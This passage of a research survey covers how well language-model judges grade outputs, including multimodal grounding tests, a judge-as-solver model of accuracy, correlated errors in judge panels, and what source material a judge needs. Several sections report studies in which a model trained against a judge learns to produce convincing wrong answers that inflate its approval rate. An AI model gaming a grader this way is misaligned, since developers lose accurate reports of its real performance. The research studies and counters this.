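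As Ko and colleagues added more text training examples, scores on text benchmarks kept rising, but scores on image benchmarks eventually fell. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes what a model learned before. A little training in judging text can therefore help a multimodal judge, but a lot may weaken its ability to process images and sound. They also tested a version with audio input on predicting how listeners would rate the quality of recorded speech and how alike two speakers sounded. It outperformed every other evaluator that had not been trained to judge audio.

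Training an evaluator on more than one medium does not guarantee that it will improve on each. In *MINOS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one evaluator to rate both text about images and images made from text. They generated ten evaluations per example with GPT-4o, kept those that agreed with human scores (or with the most common score where no human had rated the example), and balanced the number of high and low scores. Across 16 datasets, the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.38 for the starting model to 0.42, but on the two datasets of generated images it fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36 and from 0.62 to 0.60.

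### Fluent answers that contradict the image

Suppose a photo shows four parked cars, and somebody asks how many there will be after two more arrive. One answer is that there are four cars now, so there will be six, and another is that there are five now, so there will be seven. The second answer starts from a miscount, but its arithmetic is correct, so a judge that relies on the text has no way to reject it.

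In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of this kind by taking a correct answer and changing a visual detail in it, such as a colour, a count or a position. They also asked each judge a direct question about the image. When a judge failed to prefer the correct answer, they counted the error as a failure to read the image if it had also got the direct question wrong. If it had answered that question correctly, they concluded that the text had misled it.

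| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors from misreading the image | Errors despite reading it correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge (text-trained) | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Flex-Judge made a third fewer misreading errors than Qwen2.5-VL, the model it started from, but only a seventh fewer other errors. Better perception would therefore remove less than half of its remaining errors. The judges did much better when the false answer also contained bad reasoning, which they could notice without the image. Accuracy fell by more than 10% when only the visual detail was wrong.

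Park and colleagues trained Perception-Judge to correct this. For each question, it had to rank a correct answer first, one with a false visual detail second, and one with both a false detail and bad reasoning last. It received a reward of 1 for the full order, smaller rewards for partly correct orders, and none for the reverse order. They started from Flex-Judge, and training on 3,000 such sets nearly halved the cases where the judge read the image correctly but still judged wrongly. But the test used the same kind of altered answers as the training. On the comparisons without ties in MLLM-as-a-Judge, accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%.

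### Testing whether the verdict depends on the image

Removing the image and checking whether the verdict changes is not enough to test how a judge uses images. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) report that four commercial judges changed their verdicts on 77% of items when the image was blank, but on only 57% when it was the wrong image. The judges were reacting partly to the absence of an image, which is weak evidence of how they use one that is present.

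A more exact test changes the image and keeps the text the same. Suppose a chart shows sales of 40, and an answer claims that they were 60. The judge should reject the answer. The tester then edits the chart to show 60, which makes the same answer correct, and the judge should now accept it. To allow for judges that react to any change, the tester also re-encodes the original image without altering its content. Khanbayov and Kurban define the Verdict Grounding Score as

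VGS = (share of verdicts that change after the meaningful edit) − (share that change after the harmless one)

If a judge changes 60% of its verdicts after meaningful edits and 5% after harmless ones, its VGS is 0.55. A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one that changes its verdict after every meaningful edit but never after a harmless one scores 1. The score does not measure accuracy, because a judge could score 1 even if all its verdicts were wrong.

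A judge can look at the edited chart and still get a low score, because it may fail to notice that the bar is higher. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore add a second test that uses only the original chart. They check whether the judge scores the answer "40" above the answer "60". Both answers are equally plausible as text, so a judge that ignored the chart would succeed at most half the time. They call the success rate the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR).

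Under certain assumptions, the two tests together show how much worse the judge reads the edited image than the original:

drop in reading accuracy = GEDR − VGS − (share of verdicts that change after the harmless edit)

Suppose the judge with a VGS of 0.55 has a GEDR of 0.80. The drop is 0.80 − 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.20, so the judge reads the relevant detail correctly in 80% of the original images and 60% of the edited ones. The formula assumes that the verdict depends on a single visual detail and that the judge never mistakes the original value for the false one. The second assumption fails when the detail has only two possible values, as it does in two of the paper's four datasets.

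Nine judges were tested on each of four datasets. On the two larger datasets, a typical judge registered the edit for only about half of the details it could read in the original images. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the VGS was below 0.20 even though the judge passed the second test more than half the time. Anyone using only the VGS would have wrongly discarded these judges for ignoring the image.

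The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 science questions, where it detected every visual error in the original images but had a VGS of 0. Poor visual perception may not fully explain this result. Khanbayov and Kurban found that on this dataset, the cutoff they used to turn scores into verdicts hid some changes in the scores. A judge might also notice an edit but rely on its expectations instead, and the VGS cannot distinguish this from failing to notice the edit. A direct question about the edited image, like those Park and colleagues asked about unedited images, could help separate the two.

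The newest of the nine judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did best, with an average VGS of 0.70 and a GEDR of 0.87. But neither test predicted how well judges would choose among several candidate answers. VisualPRM-8B had the second-highest VGS but picked an answer that contradicted the chart 42% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a VGS of only 0.20, did so 11% of the time. Anyone who plans to use a judge to choose among answers should therefore test it on that task.

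### Comparisons with people

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) found that the best judges in early 2025 were right on 72% of its comparisons between answers to questions with images. Its successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, has harder material, including image editing and answers that mix text with pictures. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the strongest model scores 75 to 80% on it, while people score over 90%. Because the tasks changed, the models' higher score does not measure progress since 2025.

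Patel and colleagues compared an automatic judge with human raters across four media. They gave three models tools for making images, audio and video, and collected 1,499 outputs. People marked each output correct or incorrect without a rubric. Gemini 3 Flash graded the same outputs against human-written criteria, and an output counted as correct only if it met all of them. Scott's pi corrects for chance in much the same way as Cohen's kappa, but assumes that both raters use each label at the same rate.

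| Medium | Agreement | Scott's pi | Outputs graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 | 281 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 | 284 |
| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 | 519 |
| Image | 66.5% | 0.28 | 415 |

Video has the highest agreement, but its pi is well below that of audio. The figures imply that chance alone would produce about 63% agreement on video and 52% on audio, presumably because the video labels were less evenly split. Agreement on text is no higher than the average across all four media, which suggests that much of the disagreement has little to do with perception. The people and the judge also had different instructions. Patel and colleagues examined a small sample of disagreements and found that many arose because it is difficult to write criteria that cover every acceptable answer.

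Other disagreements were clearly the judge's errors. For example, it mistook a 30-second audio file for a 20-second one. Most of the outputs that the judge accepted and people rejected were edits that did not stay faithful to the user's original image or video, even though the judge had the originals for comparison.

With very long video, an evaluator must also find the relevant moment. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) uses about 100 hours of video in each of seven subjects, with questions that require evidence from two separate segments. A model then created wrong answers by changing visual details that the transcript does not reveal. The best of 17 judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash, chose the better answer in 75.4% of 630 pairs. People agreed with the intended answer in 93.0% of a sample of 152 pairs.

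No judge could take in 100 hours of video at once, so a search program selected 128 frames and the accompanying sound or transcript. Islam and Song examined 100 errors by the four strongest judges. The search had missed the evidence in about 61% of them. In another 15%, it had found the right half-minute, but the selected frames missed the relevant moment. The judges had misread a visible detail in only about 6%. Islam and Song conclude that finding the evidence is the main obstacle, but a better search would not be enough for every judge. When Qwen 3.7 Flash received material from only the two correct segments, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.6%, still far below 93%.

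Three judges trained specifically to evaluate outputs, two of them on short videos, scored between 47.8% and 52.7%, about the same as guessing. So a judge that works on short clips may fail on long collections. The benchmark's scores cannot show how well judges apply the criteria specific to sound and video, because the benchmark leaves out questions about music and tone of voice, and a search that takes two frames from each half-minute gives little information about motion.

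GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any of those 17 judges, has matched people in one narrow field, pixel art. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked ten people with art backgrounds to rank 1,200 pieces, 12 for each of 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra saw one piece at a time and scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers then left out one person at a time and measured how closely that person and the model each matched the average ranking of the other nine. On Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, the people scored between 0.465 and 0.649, and the model scored 0.554, higher than three of the ten.

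This result partly reflects how much the people disagreed. A tau of 0.554 means the judge put roughly 78% of pairs in the same order as the average ranking, and the typical person did so for only about 79%. On the benchmarks above, people reach 90% or more, so the human score was much easier to match here. The choice of judge also matters. Claude Opus 5 matched the average ranking better than one of the ten people did, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse than all ten.

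With a simple prompt, the judge's agreement with the average ranking of all ten people was 0.528. A transparent margin, which shifted the pixel blocks relative to the patches in which the model processes an image, raised it to 0.532. A rubric for each type of subject raised it to 0.544, and a reference image raised it to 0.557. Ten of the tasks asked for short animations. The people watched these play in a loop, while the judge saw the frames laid out in a single still image.

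## How well can an evaluator grade without a correct answer to compare with?

A reference answer makes grading much easier, but somebody has to write it. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour each. References written by a model are cheaper but less reliable. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used chat benchmark, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

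For many tasks, no single reference answer would be enough, because many different answers could be good, as with a thousand different travel posts about Hawaii. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that even when there are few acceptable answers, it is hard for a model to list them all, although it may judge each one well when given it.

A judge without a reference answer needs another standard of correctness. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that on factual questions it can rely on what it learned in training or search for evidence, which takes more resources.

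### The judge as a solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, propose a simple model of a judge that has only its own knowledge. To grade an answer, the judge in effect solves the question itself and checks whether the two answers match. The model has three assumptions:

1. The judge reaches its own answer independently of the candidate's answer, and it is right with probability c, its competence.
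2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers.
3. The judge accepts the candidate's answer if it matches its own and rejects it otherwise.

If the candidate is right, the judge accepts whenever it is also right, so the true positive rate is c. If the candidate is wrong, the judge accepts only if it makes the same mistake. It is wrong with probability 1 − c and then picks the candidate's particular wrong answer with probability 1/(k − 1), so the false positive rate is (1 − c)/(k − 1). AUC here equals balanced accuracy, which gives

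AUC = ½ (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. If it can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions, it accepts 60% of the correct answers and 0.4/3, or about 13%, of the wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.73. With free-text answers, two independent mistakes will almost never be identical, so the false positive rate is close to zero and AUC rises to about (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80. A judge that only guesses among k options has accuracy c = 1/k and an AUC of 0.5.

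The second assumption is optimistic, because models tend to fall for the same wrong answers. Let ρ be the share of the candidate's wrong answers that the judge also arrives at. Then

AUC = ½ (1 + c − ρ)

If a judge answers correctly in 60% of the cases where the candidate is right (c = 0.6) and gives the same answer as the candidate in half the cases where the candidate is wrong (ρ = 0.5), its AUC is only 0.55. If ρ is as large as c, the verdicts are worthless. A judge therefore has to answer questions better than by guessing to grade them, but that alone does not make it useful.

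Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, provide a realistic value for ρ. They compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected from random choice. If our judge is wrong on 40% of the questions that the candidate gets wrong, ρ is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and AUC is 0.68 instead of 0.73. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so a stronger judge's errors will not necessarily match the candidate's less often.

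### Why easy questions make a judge look better

A judge can have a high AUC without reading any answers. Suppose a candidate model answers an easy question ten times and a hard question ten times, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. The judge gives every answer to the easy question a 9 and every answer to the hard one a 3. There are 100 ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, and the scores are tied in 18. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

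To avoid this, Chen and colleagues compare correct and incorrect answers only within the same question. All such pairs in the example are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, as it should be. The method requires at least one correct and one incorrect answer to each question.

They tested their model with a program that improves written instructions for Claude Haiku. The program keeps a change if Haiku then does better on questions with known answers. Judges also scored Haiku's answers without seeing the correct ones, but their scores had no effect on which changes the program kept. They measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself. The table shows the AUC that the formula predicts from this competence and the AUC they measured.

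| Task | Judge | Competence | Predicted AUC | Measured AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Claude Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science (GPQA), 4 options | Claude Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
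| Graduate science (GPQA), 4 options | Claude Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

The prediction is an upper limit, because shared errors and random variation in the scores can only lower the result. Four of the five measurements are below it. The exception is one of the two measurements that pool different questions, which was necessary because Haiku had answered each GPQA question only once. Pooling can inflate the AUC substantially. On the factual questions, Sonnet's pooled AUC was 0.855, and about a third of its apparent advantage over guessing came from differences in difficulty between questions. Haiku may also solve science questions better when it can see someone else's reasoning, which would raise the true limit.

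A judge can beat the guessing rate on a set of questions and still grade answers to them poorly. Two other judges, DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B, solved 37% and 42% of the GPQA questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but their AUCs were 0.48 and 0.47. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% and had an AUC of 0.76. It solved only 8% of the mathematics questions, and its AUC there was 0.31, though most of its attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer.

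Measured competence depends heavily on how researchers count such unfinished attempts. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was 84.0% when they left these attempts out and 62.6% when they counted them as wrong. Leaving them out would raise the limit on its AUC from 0.75 to 0.89. Its accuracy was 54.7% on similar but less widely circulated questions, which suggests that it may have seen some GPQA answers in training.

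### Checking can be easier than solving

The formula does not cover every kind of grading. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 3,233 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer "53 and 61" takes one multiplication. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap between producing and checking from a factual gap, since it is easier to recognise a name than to recall it, and an aesthetic gap, since people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Chen and colleagues accept that their model underestimates a judge that can make an easy check, such as whether the units are right, or that has a rubric or outside evidence. They limit the model to questions with one right answer, where the judge has none of these aids.

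A judge may also do worse than the model predicts because it doesn't solve the question even when it can. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested Qwen3-4B as a judge on school mathematics problems, 93% of which it could solve. If it had compared each candidate answer with its own independent solution, it would have accepted at most 7% of the wrong ones. It accepted 71.9%, even when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain. These wrong answers came from a model trained to win the judge's approval, so they were unusually convincing, but the judge had accepted 65% of wrong answers before that training.

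The remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's. With the candidate's answer still in view, Qwen3-4B then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, accepted 3.5% under the same rule. So the first assumption, that the judge reaches its answer independently, seems to hold only if the procedure enforces it. (In one of Zhou's later experiments, the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so some of the difference there may come from extra reasoning.)

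Xu and colleagues ruled out this procedure for FARE, but Zhou's results on programming problems suggest that the right choice depends on the judge's ability. Solving the problem first made a judge with 8 billion parameters much harder to fool, but it made one with 1.7 billion slightly easier to fool, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The procedure also requires a final answer that a program can match, so it offers little help in grading a travel post.

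### References the judge writes itself

A common substitute for a human reference is one that the judge writes itself before grading. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on their finance questions and the 40 MT-Bench questions, after correcting the faulty references. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of these models then graded the responses with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with a human-written one. The researchers also recorded whether each judge's own earlier answer to the question was correct.

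The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when picking the correct response from a pair.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
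| Phi-4 | correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

These results fit the judge-as-solver model well. The judges agreed with experts mainly on questions they could answer. Writing a reference helped them on those questions, probably because it made them solve the question before looking for faults. It didn't help on questions they couldn't answer, and there GPT-4o did worse with its own reference than with none. In practice, nobody knows whether a judge can answer a new question, so self-written references will improve some verdicts and worsen others, with no way to tell which.

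The reference doesn't have to come from a person, but it does have to be right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its checked answers gave the five judges an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references and 0.46 for none. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people at least check references written by a model, which should take less time than writing them. (A subtly wrong reference can be worse than none, which the next section takes up.)

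### A frontier judge without the answer key

All the judges in that experiment date from 2024. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports a similar test with Claude Opus 5.5 and two small Qwen3 models as judges. The test used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency is for cells made in a certain way. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so they did not depend on anyone's opinion. Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

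| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, with key | Wrong answers accepted, without key | Correct answers rejected, with key | Correct answers rejected, without key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 45.7% | 16.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 58.0% | 7.3% | 22.4% |

With the answer key, Opus agreed almost perfectly with the computed answers (kappa 0.98). Without it, kappa fell to 0.56. Giving Opus the passages that the systems had retrieved raised kappa only to 0.58, because eight passages can't establish a median across hundreds of papers. The two small judges also ranked the systems badly. Both gave first place to the system that answered from memory alone, which was right 4.2% of the time.

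The 11.1% figure makes Opus look safer than it is, because many of the wrong answers came from weak systems. The best of the six systems could query the database directly and was right 52.6% of the time. Without the key, Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers. When Opus could see the database queries and their results, it caught some of the bugs, such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median, but still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. The published rates imply that Opus's balanced accuracy was 79% across all six systems but only about 69% on this one. Opus may have been partly recognising the kind of answer that is usually wrong, much like the judge that scored questions by their difficulty.

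This is a hard test for any judge, since nobody could answer most of these questions without the records. The judge-as-solver model predicts this result when competence is low, and Opus would surely do better on subjects it knows. But on the questions about a value from a single paper, it accepted 35.0% of wrong answers. Papers often report several devices, and Opus could not tell whether a plausible efficiency belonged to the right one.

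### Panels that agree and are wrong

A developer who does not trust one judge may ask several and accept an answer when they all judge it correct. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.8% of them. If the judges tend to make the same errors, the rate can be many times higher.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistake, using a panel of three models from different families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and changed a number or a name in each. To exclude claims that were too obscure, they counted only those that GPT-4o could recognise as false. All three models accepted 15.9% of the claims with a false number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They all accepted 3.1% of the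 claims with a false name, 18 times the expected rate. Getting a second opinion only when judges disagree would miss all of these claims.

When the same judges received a trusted reference, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. The altered claims were easy to check this way because each directly contradicted its reference. But Zhou and Lin also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims that other researchers had written. Giving the judges the abstracts of the relevant papers reduced unanimous false acceptances from 10 to zero.

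A panel of larger judges, two with about 70 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims, about twice as many as the small panel. None of these panels included a frontier model.

Zhou and Lin suggest first measuring a panel's shared errors on a labelled sample. If there are many, the judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, this time with a reference. On the altered FEVER claims, this removed all false acceptances and needed 50% to 62% fewer checks than giving the judges a reference for every claim. But the judges don't recheck claims the panel initially rejected, so only 58% to 64% of true claims were accepted.

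Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 30% of false claims and r is 0.36, both judges accept 16.6% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%. If r stays at 0.36 but each judge accepts only 20% of false claims, it falls to 9.8%.

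The two values of r are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They used simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Joint errors fell only from 9.8% of false claims for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, they rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

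A tester can detect some errors shared by two judges without labels. The tester asks both judges about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses errors where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are the errors one would expect from a consistent judge.

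A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

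### Is a reference-free metric just another generator?

The most general objection to grading without references predates today's judges. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) describe a text generator as a function θ(x, y), which scores an output y for an input x, together with a search for the highest-scoring output. A reference-free metric M(x, y) is a function of the same two things, so it can also serve as a generator. The best possible system according to the metric is then the one that searches for the output the metric scores highest. A reference-based metric avoids this problem because it also depends on a human-written text that the generator cannot see.

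Researchers have concluded that developers can directly optimise a metric that grades without a correct answer, that the metric favours systems similar to its own underlying model, and that it can penalise outputs better than that model's own.

One example is a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* can mean a tomcat or a hangover. Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it. It gave −1.6 to the human translation, which mentions a hangover, and a better score, −0.4, to "he has only one powerful cat".

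Deutsch and colleagues tested two translation metrics and one summarisation metric. For COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, they had a system produce many translations and kept the one with the highest score. From German to English, the translations chosen this way scored 38% higher than the best entry in a translation competition. But when they compared the optimised outputs with human references, the quality was often average or worse.

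They then used the output each metric scored highest as a reference and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. For the two translation metrics, these similarities had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with the metric's scores. Each metric was in effect comparing every translation with the one it scored highest, which is close to what Chen and colleagues assume about judges.

The formal argument does not by itself show that optimising a metric does harm, because a perfect metric would also be a function of x and y, and optimising it would do none. The harm comes from the metric's errors, so the amount has to be measured. Deutsch and colleagues did not have people rate the optimised outputs, and the metrics they used instead may favour texts that resemble the references. They cite an earlier study that found no evidence that the similarity bias had distorted Prism-src's ranking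 of systems.

Zhou's experiments suggest that the first conclusion still holds for small language-model judges. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each mathematics problem, graded them without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but still only about 20% were correct. Judges from other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers after the training. A panel of three judges, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers from before the training and 55% of those from after it.

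The judge's pass rate can exceed the model's true accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, so the model has little room to exploit the judge when most of its answers are right. Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When it could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap after training was 0.09 instead of 0.74. A large gap can also appear without training. On programming problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used reasoning to write 16 programs for each problem and chose the one it rated highest. The gap between its approval and the programs' real success rate grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59, while the success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

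Zhou's judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model would be much harder to fool on school mathematics. But Opus accepted nearly half of the wrong database answers, which suggests that an optimiser would still find plenty of errors in a frontier model's grading of questions the model cannot solve.

Kim and colleagues found evidence for the other two conclusions when they had one model judge the rest, using its own answers as the key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it could not give them credit for questions it had got wrong. This is a problem when testing a new model that may be better than every available judge.

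Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to study how systems behave, not as scores to maximise. They accept that fluency and faithfulness to a source can be judged without a reference, but think metrics for these qualities have the same weaknesses. For questions with a definite answer, it may help to have the judge work out its own answer first. When Zhou rewarded the model only if its answer matched one the judge had reached without seeing the model's, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. The model could no longer exploit the reward, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

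## What must an evaluator be shown besides the output?

A user asked an AI assistant what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed a judge this reply three times without the passages. The reply looks careful because it declines to guess, and the judge found no error any of the three times. When the judge was also shown the passages, it rejected the reply because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500.

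Nothing in the reply could have revealed this mistake. The same words would have been correct if the passages had said nothing about cost, and a judge that sees only the words has no basis for treating the two cases differently. Kumar and colleagues express this as a condition. Let w be the grounding material, a(y, w) the correct verdict on an output y given that material, and h(w) whatever part of the material reaches the judge. The judge has enough to go on if

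h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y

Two sets of material may look the same to the judge only if they call for the same verdicts. The judge doesn't need to see everything to meet this condition. For example, it can do without a passage that merely repeats another.

The judge's own knowledge can partly substitute for what it isn't shown. In the judge-as-solver model, the judge had only this knowledge. A judge can use it to catch a false claim about building costs in general, but not to determine what three particular passages said about them.

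### Judging with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source document on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With it, they scored 77.5% to 79.5%. Providing the document therefore improved accuracy much more than switching from Gemini Flash to Opus, which costs 10 to 17 times as much. A newer model might do better without the document on claims about public knowledge, but not on claims about a company's private files.

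Without the source, a judge can miss errors, as in the house example, but more often it flagged correct sentences. On news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and only 31% of the correct ones.

An evaluator that checks an answer for internal contradictions still needs to see the source, because an answer can be consistent with itself and still contradict the source. On 400 answers from RAGTruth, the dataset that includes the house question, checking for internal contradictions reduced false alarms but also lowered the share of errors found from 65% to 30%.

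The source helped little on summaries of long documents, raising balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, perhaps because the judge could not use so much text. On translations from English into two other languages, it lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the source drew the judge's attention to meaning, in languages the judge handles less well.

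This study warrants caution because all three authors work at a company, Hosho, and most of their quantitative predictions failed. Of the 81 predictions they wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met their target and 50 went in the expected direction. Outsiders cannot yet check the records, which are in a private repository. Broad contrasts, such as judging with and without the source, mostly held up, but attempts to calculate which individual items would benefit did not.

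Some results also depend on how a program matched the problems the judge reported to the errors that people had marked. Showing the judge the source raised the share of RAGTruth errors it found from 65% to 91% under one matching method, but made almost no difference under a stricter one. The LLM-AggreFact scores are better evidence because they needed no such matching.

### How much of the source

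A judge may not need much of the source if it gets the right part. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors with these sentences and 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the target set in advance. When the judge saw only the other 89% of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

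Irrelevant documents did little harm as long as the true source was also included. Adding up to ten of them lowered the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the true source with one from a different question was much worse. It led to 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. A retrieval system that fetches the wrong document can therefore make the judge less reliable than one that fetches nothing.

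These counts are higher than those for the shortened source partly because the judge given the shortened source also had a list of requirements that defined what counted as an error. The list removed an average of 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer but did not help the judge find more errors, whereas the source did.

Presentation also mattered. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88, while the share of errors found fell by only half a point. Asking the judge to restate a long document before judging reduced its accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

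### When a reference answer helps

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question, and it is usually shorter than the source. Whether it can replace the source depends on how many different answers are acceptable. The table shows Gemini Flash's balanced accuracy on news summaries and on questions with one correct answer.

| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
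| --- | --- | --- |
| No source or reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference | 61.8% | 90.3% |

On news summaries, a correct human-written reference summary did not help the judge by itself, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences with the article alone, 85% with the reference alone, and 70% with both. A reference is only one of many good summaries, so a fact it omits can look unsupported even when the article contains it. With both texts, the judge seems to have relied mainly on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article.

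When a question has only one correct answer, any answer that conflicts with the reference is wrong, so the reference is enough to judge by. Part of its advantage over the source is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more false answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%). Both experiments gave nearly the same results across three runs, though each used only one dataset and one judge.

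Reference answers can help a judge choose between two outputs on open-ended tasks. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, with GPT-4o writing most of the references. Adding a reference to two existing prompts raised average accuracy by only about 2 points. Their own prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and decide which output came closer to its quality. Accuracy with that prompt was 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for their prompt without a reference. On summaries written to a user's instructions, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.5%.

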